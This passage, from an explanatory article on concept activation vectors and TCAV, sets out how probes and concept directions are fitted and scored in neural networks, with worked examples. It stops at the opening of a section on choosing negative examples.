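# Concept activation vectors: probing neural networks for human concepts, and how the choice of negative examples changes the findings

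## What concept probing asks of a network

Concept-based probing methods test whether a trained neural network represents an idea that people have a word for, such as stripes, wheels or a person's sex, and whether the network's predictions respond to that idea. The analyst runs examples of the concept and other examples through the network, looks for a direction in the network's internal numbers that separates the two groups, and measures how the output changes along that direction. This direction is called a concept activation vector (CAV), or concept direction. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known procedure that uses CAVs, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV).

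An image classifier turns pixel values into many thousands of other numbers, none of which has a label that a person could read. These numbers do not directly show whether the classifier recognises zebras by their stripes or by the grass they tend to stand in. Kim and colleagues designed TCAV for questions of this kind, and tried it on two standard image classifiers and on a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. The method also applies to other kinds of data. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, ran it on tabular data, on film reviews and on models that combine images with text.

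### The parts of a network that the method uses

A neural network computes in layers, each of which takes the numbers from the layer before and produces new ones. The numbers that a layer produces for one input are its activations. These numbers, listed in a fixed order, form a vector, or a point in a space with one dimension per number. In ResNet-50, a common image classifier, the last blocks each produce a 7 by 7 grid with 2,048 values at each position, so the vector for one picture has 100,352 dimensions.

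A classifier computes one raw score per class, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. The gradient of a logit with respect to a layer has one entry per activation, giving the rate at which the logit changes as that activation increases. For example, if a layer had only two activations and the gradient of the "zebra" logit were (2, −1), raising the first activation by 0.01 would add about 0.02 to the logit, and raising the second by 0.01 would subtract about 0.01.

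A linear classifier multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and assigns the input to one of two groups depending on whether the total is above or below zero. The boundary between the groups is flat (a line in two dimensions, a hyperplane in more). The weights form a vector perpendicular to this boundary, called its normal vector. A concept direction is a normal vector that points towards the side where the concept examples lie.

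Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, regardless of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors with the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine similarity of 0.96. Kim and colleagues used cosine similarity to check what their directions represented. When they ranked pictures of stripes by similarity to a direction fitted on photographs of chief executives, the top three were all pinstripes.

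### Encoded and used

Concept probing is used to answer two questions that are often confused. The first is whether a layer encodes the concept, meaning that a linear classifier can find it in the activations. The second is whether the network's prediction responds to the concept, meaning that the output changes when the activations move along the concept direction.

Researchers studied the question of encoding first. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted a separate linear classifier, or "probe", to the activations of each layer of a trained network, without changing the network. On ResNet-50, the error of probes that predicted an image's class fell at almost every step, from 99% at the input to 31% after the last block. They also pointed out that a probe need not predict the classes on which the network was trained, since an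 analyst can fit one for any factor with labelled examples. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, recounts that language researchers had begun similar work at about that time, with probes for grammatical and semantic properties of words.

A linear probe measures how easily a concept can be read from a layer, not how much information the layer contains. A later layer cannot contain more information about the input than an earlier one, since it is computed entirely from the earlier one. Yet Alain and Bengio's probes did better with depth, because the network rearranges this information into a form that a flat boundary can split. A failed linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a concept is absent from a layer. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a case in which non-linear probes recovered the syntactic structure of sentences more accurately than linear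 ones did, in several languages. Users of concept directions often conclude more than a failed probe supports. For example, *FastCAV* (2025) records the working assumption that if concept images cannot be separated in a layer, the network did not adequately learn the concept.

A successful probe also needs careful interpretation, because some of what it finds was already in the input. Alain and Bengio found that the layers of a small network for handwritten digits helped a probe even before training. Random weights alone reduced the probe's test error from 8% to 2%.

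A trained network may clearly encode a property that its prediction does not depend on. Belinkov attributes this problem to the probing set-up, in which the analyst records the activations and trains the probe on them, after which the network's own task plays no part. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that activations can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

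Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this by making a property useless for the task. They trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentence pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so that tense could not help with any decision. Then they fitted a small non-linear probe for tense, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. The probe's accuracy was 82.8% on one of these models and 82.9% on a model of the same design trained on an equally large set with mixed tenses. Much of the tense information seems to have come from the word vectors, which other researchers had already trained on other text. In a separate comparison using the same design, starting from random word vectors cut the probe's accuracy from 82.5% to 61.4%.

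A more direct check is to take the property out and see what breaks. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did so with BERT, a language model that predicts words. They fitted a linear probe for a property, erased the directions it relied on from the activations, fitted another, and went on until a new probe did hardly better than always guessing the commonest label. Two of their properties make the point:

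| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction before removal | After removal | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (fine-grained) | 89.5% | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The two probe accuracies are fairly close, though always guessing the most common label already scores 58.5% on phrase ends. Removing the two concepts has very different effects. In these runs, however, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, removing phrase ends lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, about one point more than removing random directions did. So BERT uses phrase ends only a little, which the probe's accuracy does not show.

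A poor probe result also does not rule out influence on the prediction. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) studied a vision transformer, an image network that handles a picture as a set of patches. They had tuned it to count black shapes. The network gathers its answer in one extra vector, the class token. By the middle layers, a probe could read the count from that token with over 90% accuracy, yet replacing it with the token from a picture with a different count did not change the answer until the final layers. In the middle layers, probes read the count poorly from the vectors for patches that held objects, but swapping those vectors could change the answer. These results come from one model on synthetic pictures, and Huang and Chang present their explanation, that later layers are still writing into the class token, as preliminary.

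TCAV addresses whether a network uses a concept by examining the network's output. After finding a concept direction, the analyst checks whether a small step along it would raise or lower the logit of a class. *ICON decomposition* (2026) presents concept directions as a way to address this question, on the grounds that the output should show little sensitivity to a concept it does not depend on.

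The reasoning holds only if the direction represents the intended concept and nothing else. In *Explaining Explainability* (2024), Nicolson, Schut and colleagues obtained a high score for "red" from a network whose task depended on stripes and triangles, because the only red shapes in its training pictures were triangles. The accuracy of the fitted classifier does not show that the direction is right either. In *Probing the Probes* (2025), directions fitted without any examples of the concept still classified it with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for directions fitted in the usual way.

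### Stripes and zebras, from start to finish

TCAV was attractive because it requires so little. The network needs no retraining or modification. A user defines a concept by collecting examples of it, and the concept need not appear among the network's classes or in its training data. For one test, Kim and colleagues took 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine and found that "arms" mattered more to the class "dumbbell" than the other concepts they tried.

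The saliency map, the established alternative for images, marks each pixel of a single picture by how strongly the class logit responds to it. This shows where the network is sensitive but not which property of the region matters. TCAV instead gives one number for a user-named concept across a whole class of pictures.

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether stripes play a part in how a network recognises zebras. The analyst picks a layer to examine and gathers a positive set of inputs that show the concept, such as photographs of striped cloth or other striped objects. The analyst then gathers a negative set to contrast with the positive one. In the standard procedure, the negative set consists of random photographs, often from the network's own training data.

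The analyst runs both sets of pictures through the network and records the chosen layer's activations for each picture. A linear classifier learns to tell the two sets apart, and its normal vector, pointing towards the striped pictures, is the concept direction for "striped". Testing the classifier on held-out pictures indicates whether the layer encodes the concept. Nicolson and colleagues put the usual accuracy at 80 to 95%, so the classifier usually gets some pictures wrong.

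To test whether the network uses the concept when it classifies zebras, the analyst needs a third set of images, photographs of zebras. For each photograph, the analyst computes the gradient of the zebra logit at the same layer and takes its dot product with the concept direction. The result is called the photograph's conceptual sensitivity. It is positive if moving the activations slightly towards "striped" would raise the zebra logit, and negative if doing so would lower it.

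The analyst then counts how many images have a positive sensitivity. If 85 out of 100 zebra photographs do, the TCAV score is 0.85. Wenkmann and Garreau take a score near 1 to mean that the concept shifts predictions towards the class, a low score to mean that it shifts them away, and a score near 0.5 to mean that it has no consistent effect. The score depends only on the sign of each sensitivity, not its size.

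The last step is a significance test. The method needs one because a linear classifier will produce a direction from any two sets of images, even random ones, and every direction yields a score. Kim and colleagues repeat the fit, typically 500 times, with a new random negative set each time. They keep the result only if the scores differ from 0.5 consistently enough for a statistical test to rule out chance. In their zebra experiment, a direction for "dotted" scored high at one layer but failed the test.

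### A direction is a contrast

The classifier in this procedure learns whatever distinguishes two groups of activations, which may include more than the intended concept. Suppose the positive set consists of close-up pictures of striped cloth and the negative set of ordinary photographs of streets, dogs and meals. Stripes distinguish the groups, but so do a flat surface, even lighting and the lack of any background, and the fitted direction may combine all four. If the analyst replaces the ordinary photographs with close-ups of dotted and meshed cloth, those other differences largely disappear and the direction changes. Both directions would still appear as "striped" in a chart of results. Kim and colleagues use this effect deliberately when they fit one texture against others, and Nicolson and colleagues found in a study of skin-cancer images that the choice of negative set can substantially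 change what a direction means.

Even when the negatives come from the same source, each random draw gives a somewhat different direction. Wenkmann and Garreau warn that a user with the same network and the same concept pictures may get a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next, and so conclude first that the concept favours the class and then that it has no consistent effect. In practice, analysts take most care over the positive set, because somebody has to find and check pictures that show the concept. The negative set is often a random draw from the training data, although the direction depends on both sets.

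## Fitting the concept direction

The analyst must first choose a layer, and seldom knows in advance which one to use. According to *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022), simple concepts such as colours and edges tend to appear in early layers and more abstract ones nearer the output. Concepts of the same kind can also follow different patterns across layers. *FastCAV* ranked textures by how early and how well linear classifiers could find them while a ResNet-50 was training. "Wave" ranked first in the first block of layers and 32nd in the last, while "lined" stayed near the top throughout. Analysts therefore often fit a separate direction at each of several layers.

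### From pictures to a unit vector

When the chosen layer's activations form a grid, Kim and colleagues flatten the grid into one long vector, which has 100,352 entries for the last block of ResNet-50. Each feature then has a separate weight at every position in the picture, so the direction can depend on where the concept appears. Averaging each feature over all positions instead leaves only 2,048 entries but discards the location.

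The linear classifier assigns an activation vector a to the concept if w·a + b is above zero, where w holds the weights and b is the constant. The analyst divides w, the normal vector, by its length. For example, weights of (3, 4) have length 5 and become (0.6, 0.8). The division cannot change the sign of any conceptual sensitivity, so the TCAV score stays the same, but it makes the sizes of sensitivities comparable between concepts.

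The classifier's accuracy is informative only when measured on pictures it has not seen. With 120 pictures in 100,352 dimensions, a flat boundary can perfectly separate almost any two groups, even random ones. *FastCAV* used 60 pictures of each texture for fitting and drew the test pictures from another 60. Standard linear classifiers scored between 81% and 93%, depending on the network, when averaged over textures and layers.

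If the two sets are equally large, an accuracy near 50% means the classifier has found nothing that carries over to new pictures. A flat boundary may be unable to separate the sets, the pictures may be too few or too mixed, or the fitting method may be at fault. *FastCAV* reports a concept in one layer of a vision transformer on which one linear method reached 95% and another 55%, from the same activations. Unequal sets inflate accuracy, as Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) point out in *α-TCAV*. With 60 positives and 5,940 negatives, a classifier that always answers "negative" is right 99% of the time.

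A classifier can be highly accurate while relying on a difference other than the intended concept. *Probing the Probes* argues that a classifier is more likely to pick up accidental correlations than to isolate that concept. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) attributes much of this risk to the large number of dimensions, which offer many accidental ways to tell two groups apart. Testing on new pictures rules out differences found only in the training sample, but not those that also appear in the test pictures, such as the missing background in the close-ups of striped cloth.

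### Four ways to compute the direction

The negative set contains n₁ pictures with mean activation m₁, and the positive set contains n₂ pictures with mean activation m₂, for a total of n = n₁ + n₂ pictures. The label tᵢ is +1 for a positive picture and −1 for a negative one.

| Method | Direction, before scaling to unit length |
|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine (SVM) | the w that, with b, minimises (1/n) Σ max(0, 1 − tᵢ(w·aᵢ + b)) + λ‖w‖² |
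| Penalised logistic regression | the w that, with b, minimises (1/n) Σ log(1 + exp(−tᵢ(w·aᵢ + b))) + λ‖w‖² |
| Difference of means (PatternCAV) | m₂ − m₁ |
| FastCAV | m₂ − m, where m is the mean of all n activations |

The SVM is the default in the original TCAV software, and Wenkmann and Garreau describe logistic regression as the prominent option in the official code. Both methods penalize each picture on the wrong side of the boundary and add a penalty λ‖w‖² that keeps the weights small. With the SVM, a picture on the correct side stops affecting the boundary once it lies beyond a fixed margin, and the pictures that still affect it are called support vectors. With logistic regression, every picture affects the boundary, but its influence shrinks as it moves further onto the correct side.

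Pahde and colleagues derive the difference of means from a regression that predicts each activation from the label, rather than the label from the activations. The slope for one activation is its covariance with the label divided by the label's variance. With labels of 0 and 1, the covariance is (n₁n₂/n²)(m₂ − m₁) and the variance is n₁n₂/n², so the slope is m₂ − m₁. They call the result a pattern, hence the name PatternCAV.

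FastCAV looks like a different method, because it measures from the mean of all the pictures. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, show that it gives the same direction. The overall mean is m = (n₁m₁ + n₂m₂)/(n₁ + n₂), and therefore

m₂ − m = [n₁/(n₁ + n₂)] × (m₂ − m₁).

The factor is 1/2 with 60 pictures in each set and 5/6 with 300 negatives and 60 positives. It is always positive, so scaling the vector to unit length removes it.

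The practical advantage of using the means is speed, since computing them takes one pass through the data while an SVM needs many. Across the networks tested in *FastCAV*, the mean-based fit was on average 46.4 times faster than the SVM. For the last block of ResNet-50, it took 0.3 seconds and the SVM took 13.8. At those rates, the 500 refits that Kim and colleagues typically run for one concept at one layer would take two and a half minutes with the means and nearly two hours with the SVM.

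### How a better classifier can give a worse direction

An SVM or a logistic regression can point somewhere other than the difference of means because it takes account of how the activations vary together within each set. The classical formula for a linear classifier of this type, Fisher's discriminant, makes the effect visible:

w = Σ⁻¹(m₂ − m₁),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations within the sets. Its diagonal entries hold the variance of each activation, and the others show how strongly two activations rise and fall together.

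Suppose a layer has two activations. The first responds to stripes but also rises with the brightness of the picture, and the second responds to brightness alone. The positive set has mean (3, 1) and the negative set (1, 1), so the difference is (2, 0). Brightness is the same in both sets on average. Within each set, both activations have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.8:

- Σ = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]]
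- Σ⁻¹ ≈ [[2.78, −2.22], [−2.22, 2.78]]
- Σ⁻¹(2, 0) ≈ (5.6, −4.4)

Fisher's classifier puts a large negative weight on the second activation, even though that activation has the same average in both sets. Subtracting it reduces the variation that brightness causes in the first activation, so the sets overlap less. If the activations are normally distributed, Fisher's classifier labels 95% of pictures correctly, compared with 84% for a boundary based on the difference of means. But adding stripes to a picture shifts the activations along (1, 0), about 39 degrees from the classifier's direction, which is (0.78, −0.62) when scaled to unit length.

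The angle between the difference of means and the classifier's direction can reverse a finding. For a class whose logit has the gradient (1, 2), the conceptual sensitivity is 1 along the difference of means and about −0.5 along the classifier's direction. The first value would count as evidence that stripes favour this class, and the second as evidence against it.

Pahde and colleagues use this divergence to argue against classifier weights. Drawing on brain imaging research, they describe a classifier's weights as a filter that combines the concept's signal with whatever helps cancel "distractors", meaning anything in the activations unrelated to the concept label. They prove that when noise lies at an oblique angle to the concept direction, logistic regression has a better expected fit with a tilted vector than with the true direction. They also prove a similar result for an SVM on separable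 data, given enough samples.

Pahde and colleagues also show that the scale of the activations affects the fitted direction. If an activation is multiplied by γ, the concept's effect on it is also multiplied by γ, but its weight in an unpenalised logistic regression is divided by γ. Take a concept that raises two activations by 1 each and a classifier with weights (1, 1). After the first activation is multiplied by 10, the concept shifts the layer by (10, 1) and the weights become (0.1, 1). The cosine similarity between the shift and the weights falls from 1 to about 0.2. Rescaling the activations before the fit prevents this, but they write that analysts commonly skip that step.

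To test the argument on real networks, they needed concepts whose true direction they knew. They stamped a date onto some melanoma photographs in a skin-lesion collection, brightened some hand X-rays in a collection for estimating bone age, and generated cartoon birds. For each picture, they defined the true direction as the activations with the concept minus the activations without it. In every convolutional layer of VGG16, an older image classifier, the difference of means was closer to the true direction than the SVM's weights were. The SVM separated the pictures better, as expected from the worked example.

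This comparison somewhat favours the difference of means, which estimates almost the same quantity as the yardstick when the two sets are alike in everything else. The birds provide a test that does not use the yardstick. Each of the ten classes has one defining part, such as a wing of a certain shape and colour, and all other parts vary at random. A network must therefore use the defining part to classify the birds, and that part's TCAV score should be far from 0.5. With the difference of means, the average distance from 0.5 reached its maximum of 0.5 on all three networks tested. Directions from four kinds of linear classifier matched that on ResNet-18 but gave smaller average distances on VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0.

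Pahde and colleagues then used the directions to retrain networks so that they relied less on the stamped date. In VGG16, the share of the prediction attributed to the date fell from 62% to 55% with the SVM's direction and to 26% with the difference of means. In ResNet-18, the choice of direction made almost no difference to this share, which was 30% before retraining and 29% or 28% afterward.

The difference of means removes only distractors that are unrelated to the label. If the positive pictures in the example were also brighter on average, by one unit of the second activation, the difference would be (2, 1) and the direction would lean 27 degrees towards brightness. Pahde and colleagues also recommend classifier weights for detecting whether a concept is present, since the goal is then to separate positive examples from negative ones.

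### Why the methods often agree

In ordinary use, mean-based and SVM directions often differ moderately. *FastCAV* compared them for dozens of textures and found average cosine similarities between 0.81 and 0.90, depending on the network. Two unrelated directions in such a high-dimensional space would have a similarity close to 0. The mean-based classifier was more accurate in 43.6% of cases, the SVM in 36.9%, and they tied in the rest. For the class "ladybug", both methods gave "polka-dotted" and "striped" higher TCAV scores than "zigzagged", especially in later layers.

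An SVM's weight vector resembles a difference of means partly because of the number of dimensions. The vector is a weighted sum of the support vectors, with positive pictures added and negative ones subtracted, so the resemblance arises when most pictures are support vectors. In the last block of ResNet-50, 77% of the positives and 98% of the negatives were.

The penalty on the weights works the same way. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues show that in ridge regression, which predicts the label by least squares with a penalty on the squared weights, the weight vector approaches a multiple of the difference of means when the penalty is strong. The penalty in effect adds a constant to the diagonal of Σ, so the correlations have less influence on the weights. In the worked example, the second weight is −0.8 times the first without a penalty. Adding 1 to each diagonal entry changes this ratio to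 −0.4, and adding 7 changes it to −0.1.

Directions this similar can still give different findings. At the last block of ResNet-50, the average cosine similarity was 0.78, the same as between the two directions in the example, where the sensitivity changed sign. In a procedure that discovers concepts automatically from image patches, the top concept for "police van" had a TCAV score of 0.88 with the mean-based fit and 0.78 with the SVM.

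### What the means and covariances determine

Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues treat the concept direction as a random quantity, because it depends on which pictures the analyst happens to draw. If the two populations of activations have true means μ₁ and μ₂ and covariances Σ₁ and Σ₂, the difference of means has

- expected value μ₂ − μ₁
- covariance Σ₁/n₁ + Σ₂/n₂.

The first line shows that the negatives affect the expected difference as much as the positives do. In the example, the positive mean was (3, 1) and the negative mean was (1, 1). If the analyst draws the negatives from a pool whose mean is (2, 0), the expected difference becomes (1, 1), which is 45 degrees from the old direction, although the network and the pictures of stripes are the same. More pictures do not correct this because, according to the second line, a larger negative set reduces only the negatives' contribution to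 the scatter around μ₂ − μ₁. For a classifier that uses covariances, a new pool can also change Σ.

The same quantities predict held-out accuracy. The classifier's scores for each set approximately follow a bell curve, and the overlap of the two curves gives the error rate. The predicted curves closely matched the ones Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues measured on a ResNet-18, with "blue" as the concept and pure noise as the negatives. Their formulas for the difference of means hold for sets of any size, but the theory they use for ridge regression assumes more pictures than dimensions, which is rarely true of a flattened layer.

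### Regions instead of directions

All of these methods assume that a concept's examples lie on one side of a flat boundary. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) drops this assumption and allows the examples to form several clusters. It represents the concept as a region of the layer's space, found by fitting a support vector classifier with a kernel, a function that measures how similar two activation vectors are. The kernel lets the boundary curve around the clusters. If the kernel depends only on distance, the explanations stay the same when the whole space is rotated or shifted. Crabbé and van der Schaar report that regions describe the spread of a concept's examples more accurately than directions do, and that the resulting explanations come closer to human annotations. A region has no single direction along which to measure the output's response, so the TCAV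 score cannot be used unchanged. The classifier still needs a negative set to find the region's edge.

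## Directional derivatives and the score they produce

A fitted concept direction carries no information about the network's output. Kim and colleagues connect the two with a derivative.

### Conceptual sensitivity

Let a be the activations of one input at the chosen layer, h(a) the class logit that the rest of the network computes from them, and v the concept direction scaled to unit length. The conceptual sensitivity of the input is

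S = lim(ε→0) [h(a + εv) − h(a)] / ε = ∇h(a) · v,

where ∇h(a) is the gradient of the logit. The limit defines the quantity, and software computes it as the dot product. For a gradient of (0.5, −0.2) and a direction of (0.6, 0.8),

S = 0.5 × 0.6 + (−0.2) × 0.8 = 0.30 − 0.16 = 0.14.

A step of length 0.01 along the direction would therefore raise the logit by about 0.0014.

Swapping the positive and negative sets reverses v and changes the sensitivity from 0.14 to −0.14. With the difference of means, the sensitivity before scaling is ∇h·m₂ − ∇h·m₁, where the positives determine the first term and the negatives the second. For the same gradient, a positive mean of (3, 1) gives a first term of 1.3. If the negatives have mean (1, 1), the second term is 0.3 and the sensitivity is 1.0. If the negatives have mean (3, 0), the second term is 1.5 and the sensitivity is −0.2, although the input and the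 pictures of the concept are the same.

### From sensitivities to a score

The TCAV score for a concept and a class is

TCAV score = (number of class inputs with S > 0) / (number of class inputs).

Kim and colleagues compute the score over all inputs with the class label. Other researchers use different groups of inputs, which makes their scores hard to compare. Pahde and colleagues, for example, compute it over the pictures that show the concept.

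A score of 1 means that a small step towards the concept raises the logit for every input, and a score of 0 means that it does so for none. A low score is therefore as informative as a high one. A score of 0.5 is ambiguous. The concept may have little effect on the logit, so that the sign of each derivative is a matter of chance, or it may strongly raise the logit for half of the inputs and strongly lower it for the rest.

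### Signs and sizes

Suppose four inputs have sensitivities of 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 and −3. Three of the four are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75 and the concept appears to favour the class. The mean sensitivity is −2.97/4, or about −0.74, which suggests the opposite.

The argument for counting signs is that the sizes of sensitivities have no common scale. If a layer's activations were ten times as large and the next layer's weights a tenth as large, the network would produce the same outputs, but the sensitivity of 0.14 would fall to 0.014 while keeping its sign. *Best of both worlds* (Schrouff, Baur and colleagues, 2021) gives this unknown scale as the reason TCAV uses signs. Counting also limits the influence of a single extreme input.

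Kim and colleagues allow for a measure that uses sizes, and several later works adopt one. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) defines a "magnitude TCAV score" as the mean sensitivity over the inputs that the network assigns to the class. *CEBaB* (2022), a benchmark for explanations of language models, uses the raw sensitivity of each text. Captum, a software library for explaining networks, returns both a sign count and a magnitude. Captum's *Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) on Imagenet Dataset and GoogleNet model*, a tutorial, computes them for "striped" on 50 zebra photographs, with two different sets of random negatives:

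| Layer | Sign count, set 1 | Sign count, set 2 | Magnitude, set 1 | Magnitude, set 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| inception4c | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.75 | 1.97 |
| inception4d | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.20 | 1.08 |
| inception4e | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.98 | 1.17 |

The sign count barely changes when the negative examples change, but the magnitude at inception4d falls by half. Part of that fall may come from a shorter weight vector, since the tutorial does not mention scaling the directions to unit length.

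Schrouff and colleagues propose a magnitude-based alternative, Integrated Conceptual Sensitivity (ICS). It compares the input's activations a with a baseline a′, such as the activations of a plain white image:

ICS = (a − a′)·v × ∫₀¹ ∇h(a′ + t(a − a′))·v dt.

Here h is the predicted probability of the class. The factor before the integral measures how much further the input lies along the concept direction than the baseline does. The integral is the average sensitivity along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The mean ICS over the class replaces the sign count.

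In a small network that tells vertical bars from horizontal ones and practically ignores their colour, the colour concept still had significant TCAV scores in two of three layers. The concept's ICS values were close to 0, while those for orientation were near 50% for vertical bars and −50% for horizontal ones. In a standard image classifier, "ball", "hoop", "floor" and "jersey" all had a TCAV score of 1 for the class "basketball". ICS ranked the ball first and the hoop second, which TCAV could not do because it counts only the signs of the derivatives.

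ICS introduces a new choice, the baseline. For the last layer of a two-class network, and a baseline at which the prediction is 50%, Schrouff and colleagues derive

ICS = c²(p − 0.5),

where c is the cosine similarity between the concept direction and the output weights, and p is the predicted probability. An input with p = 0.9 and c = 0.5 has an ICS of 0.1. So does one with c = −0.5, which means that this version cannot separate a concept that favours the class from one that opposes it. Small errors in the direction also matter more than they do for a sign. In wide layers with few concept pictures, ICS values could fall below 0.1%, and the researchers had to enlarge the picture sets with flipped and recoloured copies.

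### Why many scores are exactly 0 or 1

Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026) prove in *E-TCAV* that the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1 if everything after the chosen layer amounts to multiplying the activations by fixed weights and adding a constant, so that h(a) = w·a + b. The gradient is then w for every input, so every input has the same sensitivity, w·v. The score is 1 if w·v is positive and 0 otherwise, whether it is computed from one zebra photograph or a thousand.

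Many image classifiers meet this condition. In ResNet-50, only an average over grid positions and one linear layer follow the last block. In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) obtained a score of exactly 0 or 1 from every run of their own TCAV code at the last layers of ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B0. Of the scores they computed with Captum, 95.8% were also 0 or 1.

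If v is the difference of means, m₂ − m₁, then w·v is the average class logit of the positive pictures, w·m₂ + b, minus that of the negatives, w·m₁ + b. The score is therefore 1 when the positives have the higher average and 0 otherwise, whichever photographs of the class are tested. Suppose the pictures of striped cloth have an average zebra logit of 2. "Striped" then scores 1 for zebras if the negatives are street scenes with an average of −1, but 0 if they are pictures of horses with an average of 3.

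Averaging over refits can hide this all-or-nothing behaviour. Aslam and colleagues tested the concept "necktie" on a network that sorts portraits into blonde and non-blonde. They used the last block of Inception-v3, an image classifier that also ends in averaging and a linear layer. Over 30 SVM refits, the mean score for non-blonde was 0.533, with a standard deviation of 0.507. Each refit can only score 0 or 1, so 16 must have scored 1 and 14 must have scored 0. Within each refit, the directional derivatives had the same sign for all the portraits, and that sign depended on the fitted direction, which a reader could not tell from the mean alone. With the difference of means, all 30 refits scored 1.

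A score of 1 can also occur when the part of the network after the chosen layer is not linear. The layers in the Captum tutorial lie well before the end of the network, and the directional derivatives for all 50 zebra photographs still had the same sign in four of the six cases. Because gradients at these layers can differ between photographs, this agreement gives at least some information about the photographs.

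An analyst who wants the share to reflect differences between inputs therefore needs a layer with some non-linear step after it. At the final block, the value of w·v is more informative than its sign, and it takes one dot product to compute. Aslam and colleagues, by contrast, recommend the layer just before the output as a fast substitute for the last five layers, because scores across those layers mostly agree. They measured agreement as 1 minus the average absolute difference between two layers' scores, and it was usually above 0.75.

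Some of this agreement is automatic. Averaging over positions is linear, so the last block of ResNet-50 must give the same score as the averaged layer after it when both use the difference of means and the same pictures. The substitute is less dependable for earlier blocks. For "striped" and several animal classes in ImageNet, a large photograph collection, agreement on ResNet-50 was 1.000 at the last block, 0.662 one block earlier and 0.352 three blocks earlier. The SVM's directions agreed less at the last block (0.950) but more at the two earlier ones (0.932 and 0.540), and Aslam and colleagues recommend the SVM in such cases. Choosing one layer also hides disagreements like those Nicolson and colleagues found, where significant scores for the same concept and class point in opposite directions at different layers.

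### From an infinitesimal step to a real change

A derivative describes the logit only near the input's activations. Suppose moving a distance t along the concept direction changes the logit by 0.14t − 0.1t². The sensitivity is 0.14, which counts as positive, yet a step of length 2 lowers the logit by 0.12. Schrouff and colleagues point out that a high sensitivity also does not determine the size of the eventual change, since moving towards the concept might raise a prediction from 0.9 to 0.92 or from 0.1 to 0.9. For similar reasons, *Contrastive Pretraining for Visual Concept Explanations of Socioeconomic Outcomes* (2024) computes sensitivities from integrated gradients, which average the gradient over a path from a baseline to the input.

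Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, replace the derivative with an actual step. Their method, RCAV, moves the activations a fixed distance along the concept direction and records the change in the predicted probability. To test it, they trained a network on images of lymph node tissue in which they had raised the contrast of the cancerous samples. They then changed the contrast of each test image by 3% and measured how far the prediction moved. RCAV's sensitivities had a rank correlation of 0.85 with these measured changes, while TCAV's had a correlation of −0.09, no better than chance.

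Pfau and colleagues conclude that the linear approximation fails even for such small changes. But their comparison does not isolate the effect of step size, because RCAV measures probabilities and TCAV, as Kim and colleagues define it, measures logits. When a network already assigns its answer a probability near 1, the logit can change a lot while the probability barely changes.

A longer step may lead to activations that no input produces. For instance, many layers replace negative values with zero, and a step along a direction with negative entries can make those zeros negative. Such values never occurred in training. Even activations that some input produces may not mean what the label suggests. Schrouff and colleagues reflected an input's activations across the concept classifier's boundary, so that the classifier gave the opposite answer. They found that an image that looked identical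 to the original could produce the reflected activations, and that the network's prediction for it was unchanged.

Adding a concept to an input differs from taking a derivative or a step inside the network. Painting stripes on a horse changes the pixels and, through them, many activations, some of which may have nothing to do with the fitted direction. Rahman and colleagues describe TCAV as a measure of association for this reason. Where two concepts tend to occur together, a score for one may reflect the other. To learn how adding or removing stripes affects the network's output, an analyst has to compare outputs on inputs with and without them.

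### Settings that change the score

The choice between logits and probabilities can reverse a sign, because raising one class's probability lowers the others'. If s_j is the sensitivity of the logit for class j and p_j its probability, the probability of zebra changes along the direction at the rate

p_zebra × (s_zebra − Σ p_j s_j).

Suppose a direction for "four-legged" has a sensitivity of 0.14 for the zebra logit, 0.5 for the horse logit and 0 for all others. For a picture that the network rates 60% zebra and 40% horse, the zebra probability changes along this direction at a rate of 0.6 × (0.14 − 0.284), or about −0.09. For a picture rated 60% zebra and 40% street, the rate is about +0.03. The logit-based sensitivity for zebra is 0.14 in both cases. *CEBaB* had to compare logit-based sensitivities with measured differences in probability, so it passed the sensitivities through a function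 that maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. This makes the ranges match but does not convert the sensitivities into changes in probability.

Kim and colleagues count a sensitivity of exactly zero as not positive, while Pfau and colleagues count it as positive. If 40 inputs out of 100 have positive sensitivities, 40 negative and 20 zero, the score is 0.40 under Kim and colleagues' rule and 0.60 under Pfau and colleagues' rule. Under Kim and colleagues' rule, a concept that cannot affect the logit scores 0, the same as one that lowers it for every input. Schnoor and colleagues, in *α-TCAV*, avoid this by replacing the yes-or-no count with a smooth curve that counts a zero sensitivity as one half.

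Software adds further choices. In the tutorial, Captum's default linear classifier is trained with stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after each example or small group of examples, but users can substitute their own classifier. The tutorial also uses integrated gradients, with five steps along the path, so its scores do not use the plain derivatives of the original definition.

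## Choosing the negative examples

The difference of means, m₂ − m₁, depends as much on the negative set as on the positive one. A feature that is equally common in both sets cancels out, and every other feature becomes part of the direction.

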